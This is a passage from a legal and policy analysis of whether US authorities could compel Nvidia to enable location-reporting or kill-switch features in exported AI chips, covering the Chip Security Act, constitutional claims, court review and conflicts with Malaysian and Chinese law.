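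This matters because some of the Act's powers are optional. Commerce "may" require enhanced mechanisms after its later studies, and a clause about what the Act directs does not limit that choice. The drafters dropped the item about modifying illicitly acquired chips, but the studies still include any method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips. On a literal reading, Commerce could decide in 2029 that chips bound for some countries need a feature that stops them from working if they leave those countries.

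Nvidia would have several good replies. All four examples of a chip security mechanism are ways of detecting whether somebody has diverted a chip, which a kill switch doesn't do. The drafters also removed the one item in the Senate bill that clearly pointed towards restricting features. And the literal reading gives odd results for the other items under the same opening. Under one of them, the Act doesn't direct Commerce to apply its requirements to companies that only manufacture chips. Read literally, that leaves the choice to Commerce, but the drafters surely meant to exempt those companies. If "direct" means more than it seems to there, it should mean more in the kill-switch clause too.

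Nvidia probably has the better argument about what the Act itself authorizes. A court reading the whole text would be reluctant to find a power to impose kill switches in a general reference to enhanced mechanisms. But that reading would not ban kill switches, because the government could still rely on other laws.

The fifth item under the same opening is to "limit any other enforcement authority" of Commerce or any other department, under ECRA or any other law. This clumsy wording literally means that the Act doesn't direct the Secretary to limit such authority, but it is fairly clearly meant to leave existing powers as they are. If BIS could lawfully make a restricting feature a condition of a licence before the Act, it could still do so afterwards. Nvidia might argue that an emergency power such as IEEPA's is not "enforcement authority", but it would still have to find something in the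 Act that took the power away.

In *Youngstown*, Congress's earlier rejection of a seizure power counted against President Truman. Nvidia could similarly argue that Congress considered features that restrict chips in 2025 and dropped them in 2026. The item on existing powers also weakens that argument, because the same text that dropped the features preserves the government's other powers.

For reporting features, the Act could strengthen or weaken the argument that BIS can already order their activation under ECRA. Nvidia might argue that Congress would not have needed a new law, with its own triggers and deadlines, if ECRA already let BIS order location checks in any chip abroad. The government would answer that Congress wanted to make BIS use powers it already had. The item on existing powers favours the government, though a judge might still wonder why Congress had limited the new duty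 to chips that move.

#### Nvidia's position

FeedBagel's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines Senate testimony request from Sen. Warren*, a news aggregator's page, notes that Nvidia's chief security officer has publicly rejected demands for backdoors and kill switches in the company's chips. The officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a hard-wired control creates a single point of failure that hackers can exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have security flaws. He distinguished hard-wired controls from optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

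Reber's distinction between a hard-wired kill switch and software that only reports is sound, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is consistent with it because the software is read-only. Reber also distinguishes optional tools from compulsory ones, but that distinction has become harder for Nvidia to maintain now that it requires many foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's public position is therefore a much better guide to how it would respond to an order for a feature that restricts a chip's use than to an order for location reports.

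### Objections to the Act

#### Feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the mandates were "potentially infeasible" was somewhat reasonable for the Senate bill, which set a 180-day deadline. But Representative Foster's account of what Nvidia told him privately, which Newsroom America relays from MIT Technology Review, suggests that the mandates are feasible. Foster trained as a physicist and has designed chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer. However, he is a cosponsor of the bill, and his account is the only evidence of those conversations.

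Nvidia has since required many foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which is better evidence than Foster's recollection. A company that does this could hardly claim that location reporting from cooperative customers is infeasible. The association could still fairly say that no system has been shown to catch a well-funded smuggler who controls the server, and that checks on older chips are weaker.

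The June amendment avoids much of the dispute and answers the industry's objection. It requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and it allows audits where location checks don't work. But a strict reading of that phrase would tie the main requirement to 2026 technology, and Commerce would have to wait for the process on enhanced mechanisms to demand anything better. If the President signed the Act in December 2026 and Commerce used all the time available, a requirement based on the first study in that process might not arrive until December 2030.

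#### Cybersecurity

Critics also argue that letting outsiders query a chip gives hackers something new to attack. The added risk is probably modest for a reporting feature. Nvidia can already send its customers signed firmware, so a thief who stole its signing key could do far more damage with malicious firmware than by making a chip answer a location request. A flaw in a reporting feature could still expose data, but it would not in itself let an attacker shut down a data centre. The objection is much stronger for a restricting feature, because a flaw in one could allow such a shutdown.

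The June amendment tries to address this. Commerce's later studies would have to consider whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities, and any enhanced requirement would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Neither safeguard does much to protect the record Commerce could keep of where each chip is and who uses it. A foreign intelligence service would find this record very useful, and the amendment contains no security standard written specifically for the record.

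#### Weak inspections and waivers

Some critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits are only "periodic", so a company that knew when inspectors were coming could hide missing chips. The Super Micro indictment makes this objection serious. Commerce could address it by requiring surprise visits, which the definition doesn't rule out. Rehman also argues that the deadlines are too long for a field as fast-moving as AI, and assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner if it chose to.

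Commerce could also waive the requirements, but only if it concluded that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security and that export controls had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. These conditions appear demanding, but Commerce itself would decide whether it had met them.

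### The clauses that Congress would have to add

A law that authorized activation in sold chips would need to cover chips that don't move. In the June amendment, Congress could replace "that is exported" with "that is or has been exported" and state that the date of export and the chip's later movements don't matter. This edit would change export control law substantially, because a Malaysian company could break American law simply by leaving its chip as it was. Congress would be wise to say this explicitly, since courts might otherwise read the new words in line with ECRA's focus on exports and transfers.

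The law would also have to name the company that does the work. A clause for reporting features might read: "The Secretary may order the designer of a covered product to develop, sign and distribute an update that enables location reporting in units already sold." The words "develop, sign and distribute" would settle whether a power to obtain information or verify a location includes a power to make Nvidia write code. The clause would need an exception for models that can't support the feature. It should also require Commerce to use location reporting where it works, because Commerce could otherwise still rely on audits.

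Congress would also need to require owners to install the update. It could give them 90 days and then make it unlawful to rent out an unmonitored chip, similar to recall law's rule for rental cars. Sites that stay offline for good reasons would need an alternative, such as surprise inspections. An American court could not easily enforce the duty against a company in Kuala Lumpur, but Congress could expressly allow BIS to refuse new chips, drivers and repairs to an owner that doesn't comply. That would remove the doubt about whether BIS can use new licences to demand changes to old chips.

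If an activation order required a finding that smugglers were diverting a particular chip model, much as a recall requires a safety defect, Congress should make Commerce base that finding on published evidence. Commerce should also have to show that inspections and sales records were not enough to trace the chips. Nvidia and chip owners should be able to contest the finding before the order takes effect. Without these requirements, Commerce could order activation in every model as a precaution, with little evidence of diversion.

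Congress should deal separately with features that restrict chips. The safest provision would apply only to listed chips for which Commerce had good evidence of illegal export, and would require a reversible limit before a permanent shutdown. It would also have to replace the June amendment's kill-switch clause, since a law that both authorized and disclaimed such features would invite litigation. If Congress wanted the ban that supporters describe, it would need equally plain words, such as "No department may require a kill switch under this or any other law."

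The law would need another provision for smuggled chips, because General Prohibition Ten bars Nvidia from knowingly servicing them. The provision could treat an activation order from BIS as permission to send the update and as any export licence the software requires, so that Nvidia would not need separate approval.

Congress would also have to decide who pays for the update and who is liable if it goes wrong. It could follow recall law and charge the designer, which is easier to justify for a location check than for a year of new engineering. It could copy the Defense Production Act's protection from damages, but after the Agent Orange case it would have to promise reimbursement expressly if it wanted the government to cover Nvidia's legal costs. Congress should also limit what the feature may report. Checking for smuggling requires a chip's identity and approximate location, but not details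 such as which AI model a hospital is running.

None of these provisions would apply to the Virginia chip unless Congress also removed the June amendment's exclusion of chips in the United States. Congress would then need a different justification for the order, because the risk of smuggling to China is a weak reason to monitor a chip that an American company lawfully keeps and uses in the United States.

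## Constitutional limits and court review

Even if a statute clearly authorized activation orders, each order would have to satisfy the Constitution. A chip owner could argue that the order takes its property or searches its equipment, and the designer could argue that the order forces it to speak. These arguments are mostly weak against a reporting feature, but some are considerably stronger against a restricting one. Whether a judge would properly consider them depends partly on which law the government used, because Congress has barred the usual way of challenging ECRA decisions in court.

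### Property and compensation

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The government must pay whenever it physically acquires or occupies property, however small the loss. If it only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually apply a looser test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), and owners usually lose.

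The rule on physical takings covers machines as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme to stabilize raisin prices required growers to hand over 47 per cent of their crop in one season and 30 per cent in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Supreme Court held that the programme was a physical taking because ownership of the raisins passed to the government. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much without being a physical taking.

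*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking too, although the organizers came and went. But it kept the looser test for limits on how owners use their property, as AgriLife's *US Supreme Court Sides with Agricultural Employers in Takings Case* (2021) explains. Chief Justice Roberts also noted that the government may require inspections as a condition of permits and licences, according to Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access to employees is unconstitutional* (2021).

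An owner could argue that a reporting feature physically occupies its chip, because firmware takes up a little space. In a 1982 case, the Supreme Court ruled that a landlord was owed compensation for having to let a cable company put a small box on her roof. However, the Court said in the same case that the government may require landlords to install smoke detectors. A location check is more like a smoke detector, because it runs on the owner's own equipment and gives nobody else the use of it. The owner also loses almost no computing power, so it would probably have no claim under the looser test either.

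When a feature restricts a chip, the owner loses something that the government doesn't acquire. Courts would therefore probably treat an order to activate the feature as a limit on use, unless officials kept some of the computing power for themselves.

#### A fleet that loses a fifth of its capacity

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips that are worth $30,000 each, and an activation order cuts their capacity by 20 per cent for the rest of their working lives. If their value falls in proportion, the loss is

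$$10{,}000 \times \$30{,}000 \times 0.20 = \$60 \text{ million}$$

The government would probably owe nothing for slowing all 10,000 chips, but if it had instead taken 2,000 of them for its own laboratories, it would owe their market value, which is also $60 million.

Under *Penn Central*, courts consider the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The Federal Circuit's *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) shows how large the impact usually has to be. Congress had stopped the owner of a New Orleans apartment complex from paying off its mortgage early, which kept the complex in a low-rent housing programme for about five extra years. The court held that an 18 per cent loss was too small to support a claim. It had earlier required compensation for a 77 per cent loss, and knew of no case where a court had found a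 taking for a loss below 50 per cent.

The chip owner would do better to measure its loss by profit. Suppose the fleet brings in $100 million a year and costs $75 million a year to own and run. If revenue falls by a fifth and costs stay the same, annual profit drops from $25 million to $5 million, a fall of 80 per cent. The housing case involved almost the same choice of measure. The New Orleans owner had lost 81.25 per cent of its return during the five years, but an earlier decision required the court to compare the loss with the property's income over its remaining life, which gave the figure of 18 per cent.

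The judges warned that general use of that method would "virtually eliminate all regulatory takings" for temporary restrictions, and they confined it to cases under the two housing laws. If a court applied it to chips with five years of life left, even a complete shutdown for one year would count as a loss of only about 20 per cent.

A permanent shutdown would give the owner a much stronger claim to compensation, but wouldn't guarantee it. The Supreme Court requires compensation when a regulation destroys all the value of land, with narrow exceptions. But it has said that owners of personal property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

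#### Losses from sanctions and export controls

Courts are even less willing to order compensation when the government acts for national security. In *Chris Paradissiotis v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2002), a Cypriot oil executive held options to buy shares in an American company. The Treasury froze his American assets because he was a director of a company that Libya controlled, and it refused him a licence to use the options before they expired in 1997. The court held that the government owed him nothing, because sanctions would hardly work if their targets could "simply stand in line to be compensated". It cited its earlier decisions against people who had lost contracts or trade because of sanctions and import bans. The Federal Circuit (2018) ruled similarly against American families who lost their claims against Libya over an airline bombing when the government settled with that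 country.

The government would rely heavily on these cases, but they don't cover every chip owner. Paradissiotis joined the Libyan-controlled company four years after the sanctions began, so he knew the risk. A company that bought chips for a data centre in Virginia had no such warning that the government might slow them. The court also described the losses as affecting "contract-based interests and expectations", whereas the Virginia company owns its machines outright. The owner of the Malaysia chip is in between, because it bought a product it knew was subject to American export rules, but those rules didn't provide for slowing a chip that stayed where it was.

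The government would almost certainly owe the holder of a smuggled chip no compensation for disabling it, since it can generally confiscate smuggled goods without paying for them.

### Code as speech

Apple argued in the San Bernardino case that an order to write and sign software would violate the First Amendment, but no court decided the point. The main precedents on code come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export.

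In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel in California ruled for a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech, and that the government's licensing rules gave officials too much power to suppress it. The court withdrew the opinion so more judges could rehear the case, but the government then loosened the rules and the rehearing never happened. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Because code also makes machines work, the court said the government could regulate it if the rule served an important interest unrelated to expression and restricted no more speech than necessary.

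Both of these programmers wanted to publish their work, whereas Nvidia would be refusing to write something. The Constitution generally protects people from compelled speech too, but Nvidia would have trouble showing that its firmware is protected speech. It ships firmware as compiled code, which chips can run but people can barely read, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether code in that form is protected. The government would say that it is regulating a product rather than speech, as it does when it requires airbags, even though engineers have to write things down to comply with that rule too.

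The signature gives Nvidia a somewhat better argument. Customers treat signed firmware as Nvidia's assurance that the code is genuine and safe, and Nvidia might believe that a restricting feature makes its chips less safe. The government would answer that a cryptographic signature only lets the chip verify who approved the file, and that Nvidia is free to criticize the order publicly. A court would probably uphold an order for a reporting feature. It might look more closely at an order for a restricting feature, because it would have to ask whether location reports would have been enough.

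Secrecy would change this analysis. If the government told Nvidia to describe a driver with a hidden location check as a set of bug fixes, Nvidia would have to make a misleading statement to its customers. Courts are much less tolerant of orders to do that than of orders to write code.

### Location reports as searches

The Fourth Amendment protects people, and to some extent businesses, from unreasonable searches and seizures. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the police had physically intruded on his property to get information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that it was also a search when police obtained at least seven days of a phone's location records from the phone company.

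The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had made Google identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union, and obtained about two hours of one man's location data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the Court ruled six to three that this was a search, even though the period was short and the man had agreed to let Google collect the data. The government can therefore no longer assume that collecting a few location pings is not a search, or that an owner loses all protection by sharing data with Nvidia.

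However, these decisions on records depend on how much a phone reveals about its owner's life. The law firm alert *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026) notes that the Court in *Carpenter* emphasized the "revealing" nature of phone data and the place of phones in modern life. A chip installed in a rack doesn't track a person's visits to a doctor or a church, and if it keeps reporting the same building, its location data reveals little that the electricity company doesn't already know.

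The Virginia owner has a better argument under *Jones*, because that decision doesn't depend on privacy. If the government makes Nvidia put code on the owner's chip to get information, the owner can argue that the government has intruded on the owner's property, as the police did with the car. Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Chatrie* also helps, since he treated location records as the man's own "papers and effects" even though Google held them. It is uncertain whether a firmware update counts as a physical intrusion, but a careful government would plan as if it does.

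#### Searches without a warrant

Even if activation is a search, the government may not need a warrant. Courts allow warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries if the government has a substantial interest, needs the inspections, and works under a law that limits inspectors' discretion. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had put only four industries in this group (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It held that ordinary businesses must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for records before they face a penalty for refusing it.

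Lower courts have split over compulsory tracking. In 2016, an appeals court in Chicago upheld a federal rule requiring trucks to have electronic logs of drivers' hours and locations, because trucking is closely regulated. In 2023, an appeals court in New Orleans struck down a Commerce Department rule requiring charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry devices that sent their GPS position every hour. The judges held that the fisheries law didn't authorize the rule, even though the law mentioned devices to help enforcement, and they had serious Fourth Amendment concerns. That decision would help Nvidia argue that ECRA's "measures for compliance" don't include location checks.

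The trade in chips for export is more like the closely regulated gun and trucking industries than the hotel business is, because the government has regulated sales of these chips in detail since 2022. It is harder to call American data centres closely regulated if they never export anything. Officials could avoid much of the difficulty by asking the Virginia owner only for the chips' serial numbers and the building they are in, and by letting it take objections to a judge. Requiring reports on what the chips are computing would need much stronger justification, since the reports could expose trade secrets or customers' private data.

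Stopping a chip is better described as a seizure, because it interferes with the owner's possession. The FBI used that word for the commands it sent to infected routers. A seizure must be reasonable, and due process normally requires the government to give the owner notice and some chance to respond beforehand, except in an emergency. An order to shut down the Virginia chip without warning would therefore need facts showing an emergency involving that chip, not just a general fear of smuggling.

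### New duties for old sales

Congress can pass civil laws that apply to the past, but courts expect it to say so clearly. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a woman who had suffered sexual harassment at work sought damages under a law that Congress passed while her case was on appeal. The Supreme Court refused to apply the law to her case. It held that courts should not read a law to "impose new duties with respect to transactions already completed", or to have certain other retroactive effects, without a clear instruction from Congress.

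Agencies face a stricter rule. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they can't make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given them that power. The health department had lost a case over a 1981 rule on Medicare payments because the department had skipped public comment. It reissued the rule in 1984, applied it to the earlier period and demanded more than $2 million back from a group of hospitals. ECRA doesn't expressly authorize retroactive rules about sold chips.

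If BIS required everyone who has sold an advanced chip since 2022 to develop an update for it, Nvidia could argue that the rule adds a duty to its sale of the Malaysia chip, which it had already priced and completed. The government would answer that the rule concerns what the chip does next year. The Supreme Court accepted in *Landgraf* that a law isn't retroactive just because it upsets plans. For example, a ban on gambling hurts someone who has already started building a casino, but it governs only future gambling.

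The wording of the order would therefore matter. A rule that lets advanced chips run after July 1 only if they report their location governs future use, so a court would probably treat it as prospective. This approach works better for duties on owners than for duties on Nvidia, whose only link to a particular chip may be the past sale. If Nvidia still supplies drivers for the chip, the government can base the duty on that continuing business. Fining Nvidia for not including the feature in 2024 would be plainly retroactive. An owner's objection is stronger when the feature restricts the chip, because the owner loses part of a use it had already bought.

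### Suing over an export control order

People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside actions that are unlawful, arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA from the APA's court review provisions and from the usual duty to take public comment on new rules. The exemption doesn't cover civil penalties or one part of the law on foreign boycotts. The House's June 2026 amendment would apply the same exemption to the Chip Security Act.

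A company can still argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. FedEx tried this after paying $370,000 and then $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped customers ship goods without licences. It objected that BIS was holding it liable for shipments it didn't know were illegal. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). It held that a challenger must show more than an ordinary legal mistake. The agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The judges compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and said they defer more to the government on national security. In 2025 the Supreme Court endorsed a similarly narrow view of such claims in a case about nuclear waste.

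This standard could decide a dispute over activation. Nvidia may be right that ECRA gives BIS no power over firmware in chips that aren't being moved, but the statute doesn't address the question, so it doesn't clearly prohibit BIS from exercising that power.

The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) weakens Nvidia's position. BIS had put a Chinese spinning mill on its Entity List, which cuts companies off from American exports, because it concluded that the mill used forced labour. The mill argued that the statute's section on the list mentioned threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. The court answered that BIS's power to take "any other action" necessary to carry out ECRA "comfortably" covered the listing. The government would cite this ruling to support a location check. Nvidia could reply that BIS only blocked exports to the mill,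 whereas a location check would make an American company write code. The distinction is fair, but it might not be enough under such a deferential standard.

Courts can also hear constitutional claims, because they don't assume Congress meant to block such claims unless it says so clearly. Nvidia could raise its free speech argument, and the Virginia owner could raise its search argument, without relying on the APA.

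Nvidia could also disobey the order and defend itself when the government tried to punish it. ECRA requires a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, and in a criminal trial the government would have to convince a judge that the order was lawful. The Horne family successfully challenged the raisin programme by fighting their fine. But Nvidia would risk its export licences as well as a fine, so it would probably look for a safer way to object.

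#### After *Loper Bright*

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts for 40 years generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find an agency's views persuasive. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers this a particular concern for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" to justify its Entity List.

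*Loper Bright* probably matters less for ECRA than this suggests. The Court based the decision on the APA's section on judicial review, which is one of the sections that ECRA makes inapplicable. A judge who thinks BIS has misread ECRA must still ask whether the mistake was extreme. *Loper Bright* may matter more if Nvidia defends itself against a penalty or a prosecution, because the court would then have to decide what the law requires.

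Nvidia would have a noticeably better chance in court against an agency order under the Defense Production Act or IEEPA than against the same order under ECRA. The Defense Production Act exempts regulations from the APA's procedural sections, though the U.S. Code normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on them. The exemption doesn't cover the APA's sections on court review. IEEPA has no exemption like ECRA's, so companies can challenge agencies that carry out sanctions. A judge could therefore decide independently whether signing firmware is a dealing in foreign property, or whether a priority order can demand a shutdown feature. The APA doesn't cover the President, but a company can usually sue the officials who enforce an order that the President signs.

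### Who could sue

Nvidia could easily show that an activation order affected it, because the order would require it to act. It could claim that BIS exceeded its powers or that the order compelled speech. It couldn't claim compensation for slower chips that belong to its customers. It might have its own property claim if the government demanded the signing key itself, because the Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. But Nvidia may not want to challenge the agency that licenses its exports. FedEx gave up its right to contest the two settlements before it sued over BIS's general policy.

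The Virginia owner has the strongest constitutional claims and less reason to fear BIS. It would have to split its case between two courts, as Paradissiotis did. An ordinary federal court could block the order, but a claim for more than $10,000 in compensation belongs in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. Paradissiotis first applied for a licence in 1993 and lost his final appeal in 2002. An AI chip could be obsolete long before such a slow case ended, so an early court order suspending activation would help the owner more than a later payment. The owner would also have to know about the government's order to challenge it, and if the government sent that order only to Nvidia, the owner might not find out until the new driver arrived.

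A foreign owner can sue in an American court but has fewer constitutional rights than an American owner. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory don't have rights under the American Constitution, and in 1990 it refused to apply the Fourth Amendment to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The owner of the chip in Malaysia would therefore be unlikely to win a speech or search claim.

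The Malaysian company's property claim would also be difficult. The owners of a Sudanese factory that American missiles destroyed in 1998 sought $50 million in compensation and lost, according to vLex's *War Reparations*. In 2008 an appeals court rejected a claim by an Uzbek woman who blamed the American embassy for the demolition of her cafeteria, because she had no substantial connection to the United States. The Malaysian company could argue that its purchases from Nvidia are such a connection. It could sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if Malaysia lets Americans bring similar claims against its government.

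Foreign companies do better in court when they can use the APA. In the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a Chinese drone maker challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It lost its due process claim because the listing had not shut it out of its business, where it was still the market leader. But the court reviewed the Pentagon's evidence under the APA and sent part of the case back because the public record didn't support one of the required findings. If BIS ordered activation under ECRA, the Malaysian owner couldn't ask for APA review.

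The holder of a diverted chip is unlikely to sue, because it would have to tell an American court that it has the chip and how it got it, and might then face prosecution.

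## Chips abroad and the powers of other governments

Malaysian law applies to a chip in Kuala Lumpur, to its owner and to any data sent out of the building, so an owner who would probably lose in an American court might have a better chance in a Malaysian one. An American order can still bind Nvidia, because its headquarters are in California, where an American court can punish it for refusing.

The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law* (1987), a summary by American scholars that judges often consult, says a country generally may not require someone to do something in another country that is illegal there. Nvidia would write and sign an update in California, so Malaysian law would not block that part of an order. The owner's engineer would install it in Malaysia, where Malaysian law applies. Sending the update is harder to classify, because Nvidia would act in California but the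 change would happen in Malaysia.

Allied governments have resisted American export rules that applied to deals already made. In June 1982, President Ronald Reagan tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe by extending American controls to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies, even for contracts already signed. Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary, stopped a delivery of vibration detectors bound for the Soviet Union. A court in The Hague held that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale and ordered Sensor to deliver. Reagan lifted the controls in November. An order to Nvidia would have a better legal basis because Nvidia is an American company, but the Malaysian owner could make much the same complaint as Sensor's customer.

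### The Malaysia chip under Malaysian law

#### Changing someone else's computer

Section 5 of Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act 1997, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, makes "unauthorized modification of the contents of any computer" a crime. The maximum penalty is a fine of RM100,000 or seven years in prison, according to Malaysiakini's *Computer hacking a crime*. In July 2026, both houses of Parliament passed a bill to replace the Act. *Cybercrimes Bill 2026*, a summary by the law firm Azmi & Associates, describes the bill as awaiting royal assent.

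Malaysia's Cybercrimes Bill would make it a crime to intentionally modify data "without authority or lawful purpose" in a way that interferes with the data's lawful use. Seriously hindering a computer system would be a graver offence, punishable by up to RM500,000 in fines, seven years in prison, or both. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026), Malaysia could prosecute people who committed these offences from abroad, as long as the computer was in Malaysia.

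Much would depend on what the owner agreed to. If Nvidia openly describes a location check and the owner's engineer installs it, the owner has authorized the change, but if Nvidia hides the check in a driver described as a bug fix, the owner has agreed only to the bug fix. A feature that restricts the chip is riskier, because slowing a chip against its owner's wishes looks a lot like hindering a computer system. If the data centre were part of Malaysia's critical information infrastructure, the maximum penalty would rise to a fine of RM1 million and ten years in prison, even if nobody was hurt.

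Nvidia could argue that obeying an American order is a "lawful purpose", but a Malaysian judge would probably ask whether the purpose was lawful in Malaysia. The bill protects service providers that act in good faith to comply with it, but that protection doesn't cover a company complying with another country's law. The United States would be unlikely to extradite an engineer for obeying an American order, so Nvidia's staff in Malaysia would face more legal risk than its staff in California.

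#### Data about the chip

Malaysia's data protection law covers information about identifiable people. A report giving only a chip's serial number and the address of its data centre identifies a machine, so it should raise few issues under the law. A report on who is renting the chip could name individual customers or employees, and the owner would then have to meet the law's conditions for sending personal data abroad.

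Data localisation rules require companies to keep certain data inside a country. Malaysia has no general rule of this kind for commercial data, but a bank or government department that rents the chip may have promised its regulator that nothing will leave the country. A location check can be designed to comply with such a promise because it doesn't need access to the tenant's files. A cautious tenant might still object to Fleet Intelligence, which also reports how heavily each chip is used.

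#### The sales contract

Under Malaysia's Sale of Goods Act 1957, a seller normally promises that the buyer will enjoy "quiet possession" of the goods. English law has the same rule, and in *Rubicon Computer Systems v. United Paints* (2000) an English appeal court held that a supplier broke it by putting a time lock in a customer's computer system. Malaysian judges often consider English decisions, so an owner could make a strong claim if the seller activated a feature that slowed the chips. A feature that only reported the chips' location would hardly disturb the owner's possession.

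That promise comes from the seller, which may be a server builder rather than Nvidia. Many sales contracts require the buyer to obey American export rules, which could help if the activation order were valid under those rules. Some also excuse a seller when a government's action prevents it from performing. A clause that explicitly allowed later governance features would be much safer for Nvidia, but it would have to be in the contract before the sale.

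Malaysia could resolve most of these conflicts by making its own rule that chip owners must install a location check. Owners would then have a legal duty that the United States can't easily impose. Malaysia already has some interest in knowing where American AI chips go, since it began requiring permits for their export or transshipment in July 2025.

### When foreign law forbids compliance

American courts don't automatically excuse a company from an order because obeying it would break foreign law. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover property that the United States had seized during the Second World War. It failed to hand over banking records because Swiss law made disclosure a crime. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could order the company to produce the records but shouldn't have dismissed its case, since it had tried in good faith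 to comply.

In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), two French aircraft makers were sued over a crash in Iowa, and a French law barred them from supplying evidence for foreign court cases. The Supreme Court held that such a law doesn't remove an American judge's power to demand the evidence. The judge should consider how important and specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how much each country's interests would suffer.

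Judges have enforced such demands against Chinese companies. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld fines of $50,000 a day on banks that refused to produce records in an investigation into North Korea's weapons financing. The banks argued that Chinese law required the United States to ask the Chinese government for the records instead, but the court thought such a request was unlikely to work.

These cases would help the government obtain location data that Nvidia already holds. They support an activation order less, because the companies in them only had to hand over existing records. Changing a machine in Malaysia is a greater intrusion, and a judge might reasonably ask why the United States hadn't first requested an inspection through the Malaysian government. Nvidia would be wise to ask Malaysia for permission and keep a record of the answer. Even if Malaysia's refusal didn't excuse Nvidia,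 the Swiss case suggests it could reduce the penalty.

### China's response to tracking

China objected to tracking features before the United States had required any. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, its weaker chip for China. The regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). It told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks and provide supporting documents. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let sales of the H20 resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

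According to TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already "mature". It cited no test of its own. It acted under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had gone beyond asking questions and urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia told some suppliers to stop working on the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Fear of tracking was probably only part of the reason, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But a bill in Congress had given officials a respectable argument against Nvidia,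 and an actual activation order would strengthen that argument.

#### Penalties for obeying Washington

Chinese law can also punish companies for complying with foreign restrictions. On April 13, 2026, China published Decree 835, a set of rules against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, officials consider whether a foreign measure breaks international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. They may also consider any other relevant factor. Once they identify a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so.

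Officials can put a foreign company that does so on a Malicious Entity List, freeze its assets in China, fine it and stop it from trading there. They can also issue an order forbidding a particular company to comply. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue for compensation in a Chinese court.

Under these rules, the United States could reasonably claim a connection to the diverted chip, because Nvidia is American and the chip left its permitted country illegally. But breaking American export rules isn't in itself a crime in China, so a Chinese court might treat the chip's holder as an ordinary owner whose property Nvidia had damaged. Nvidia has staff and customers in China, so it couldn't safely ignore a judgment there.

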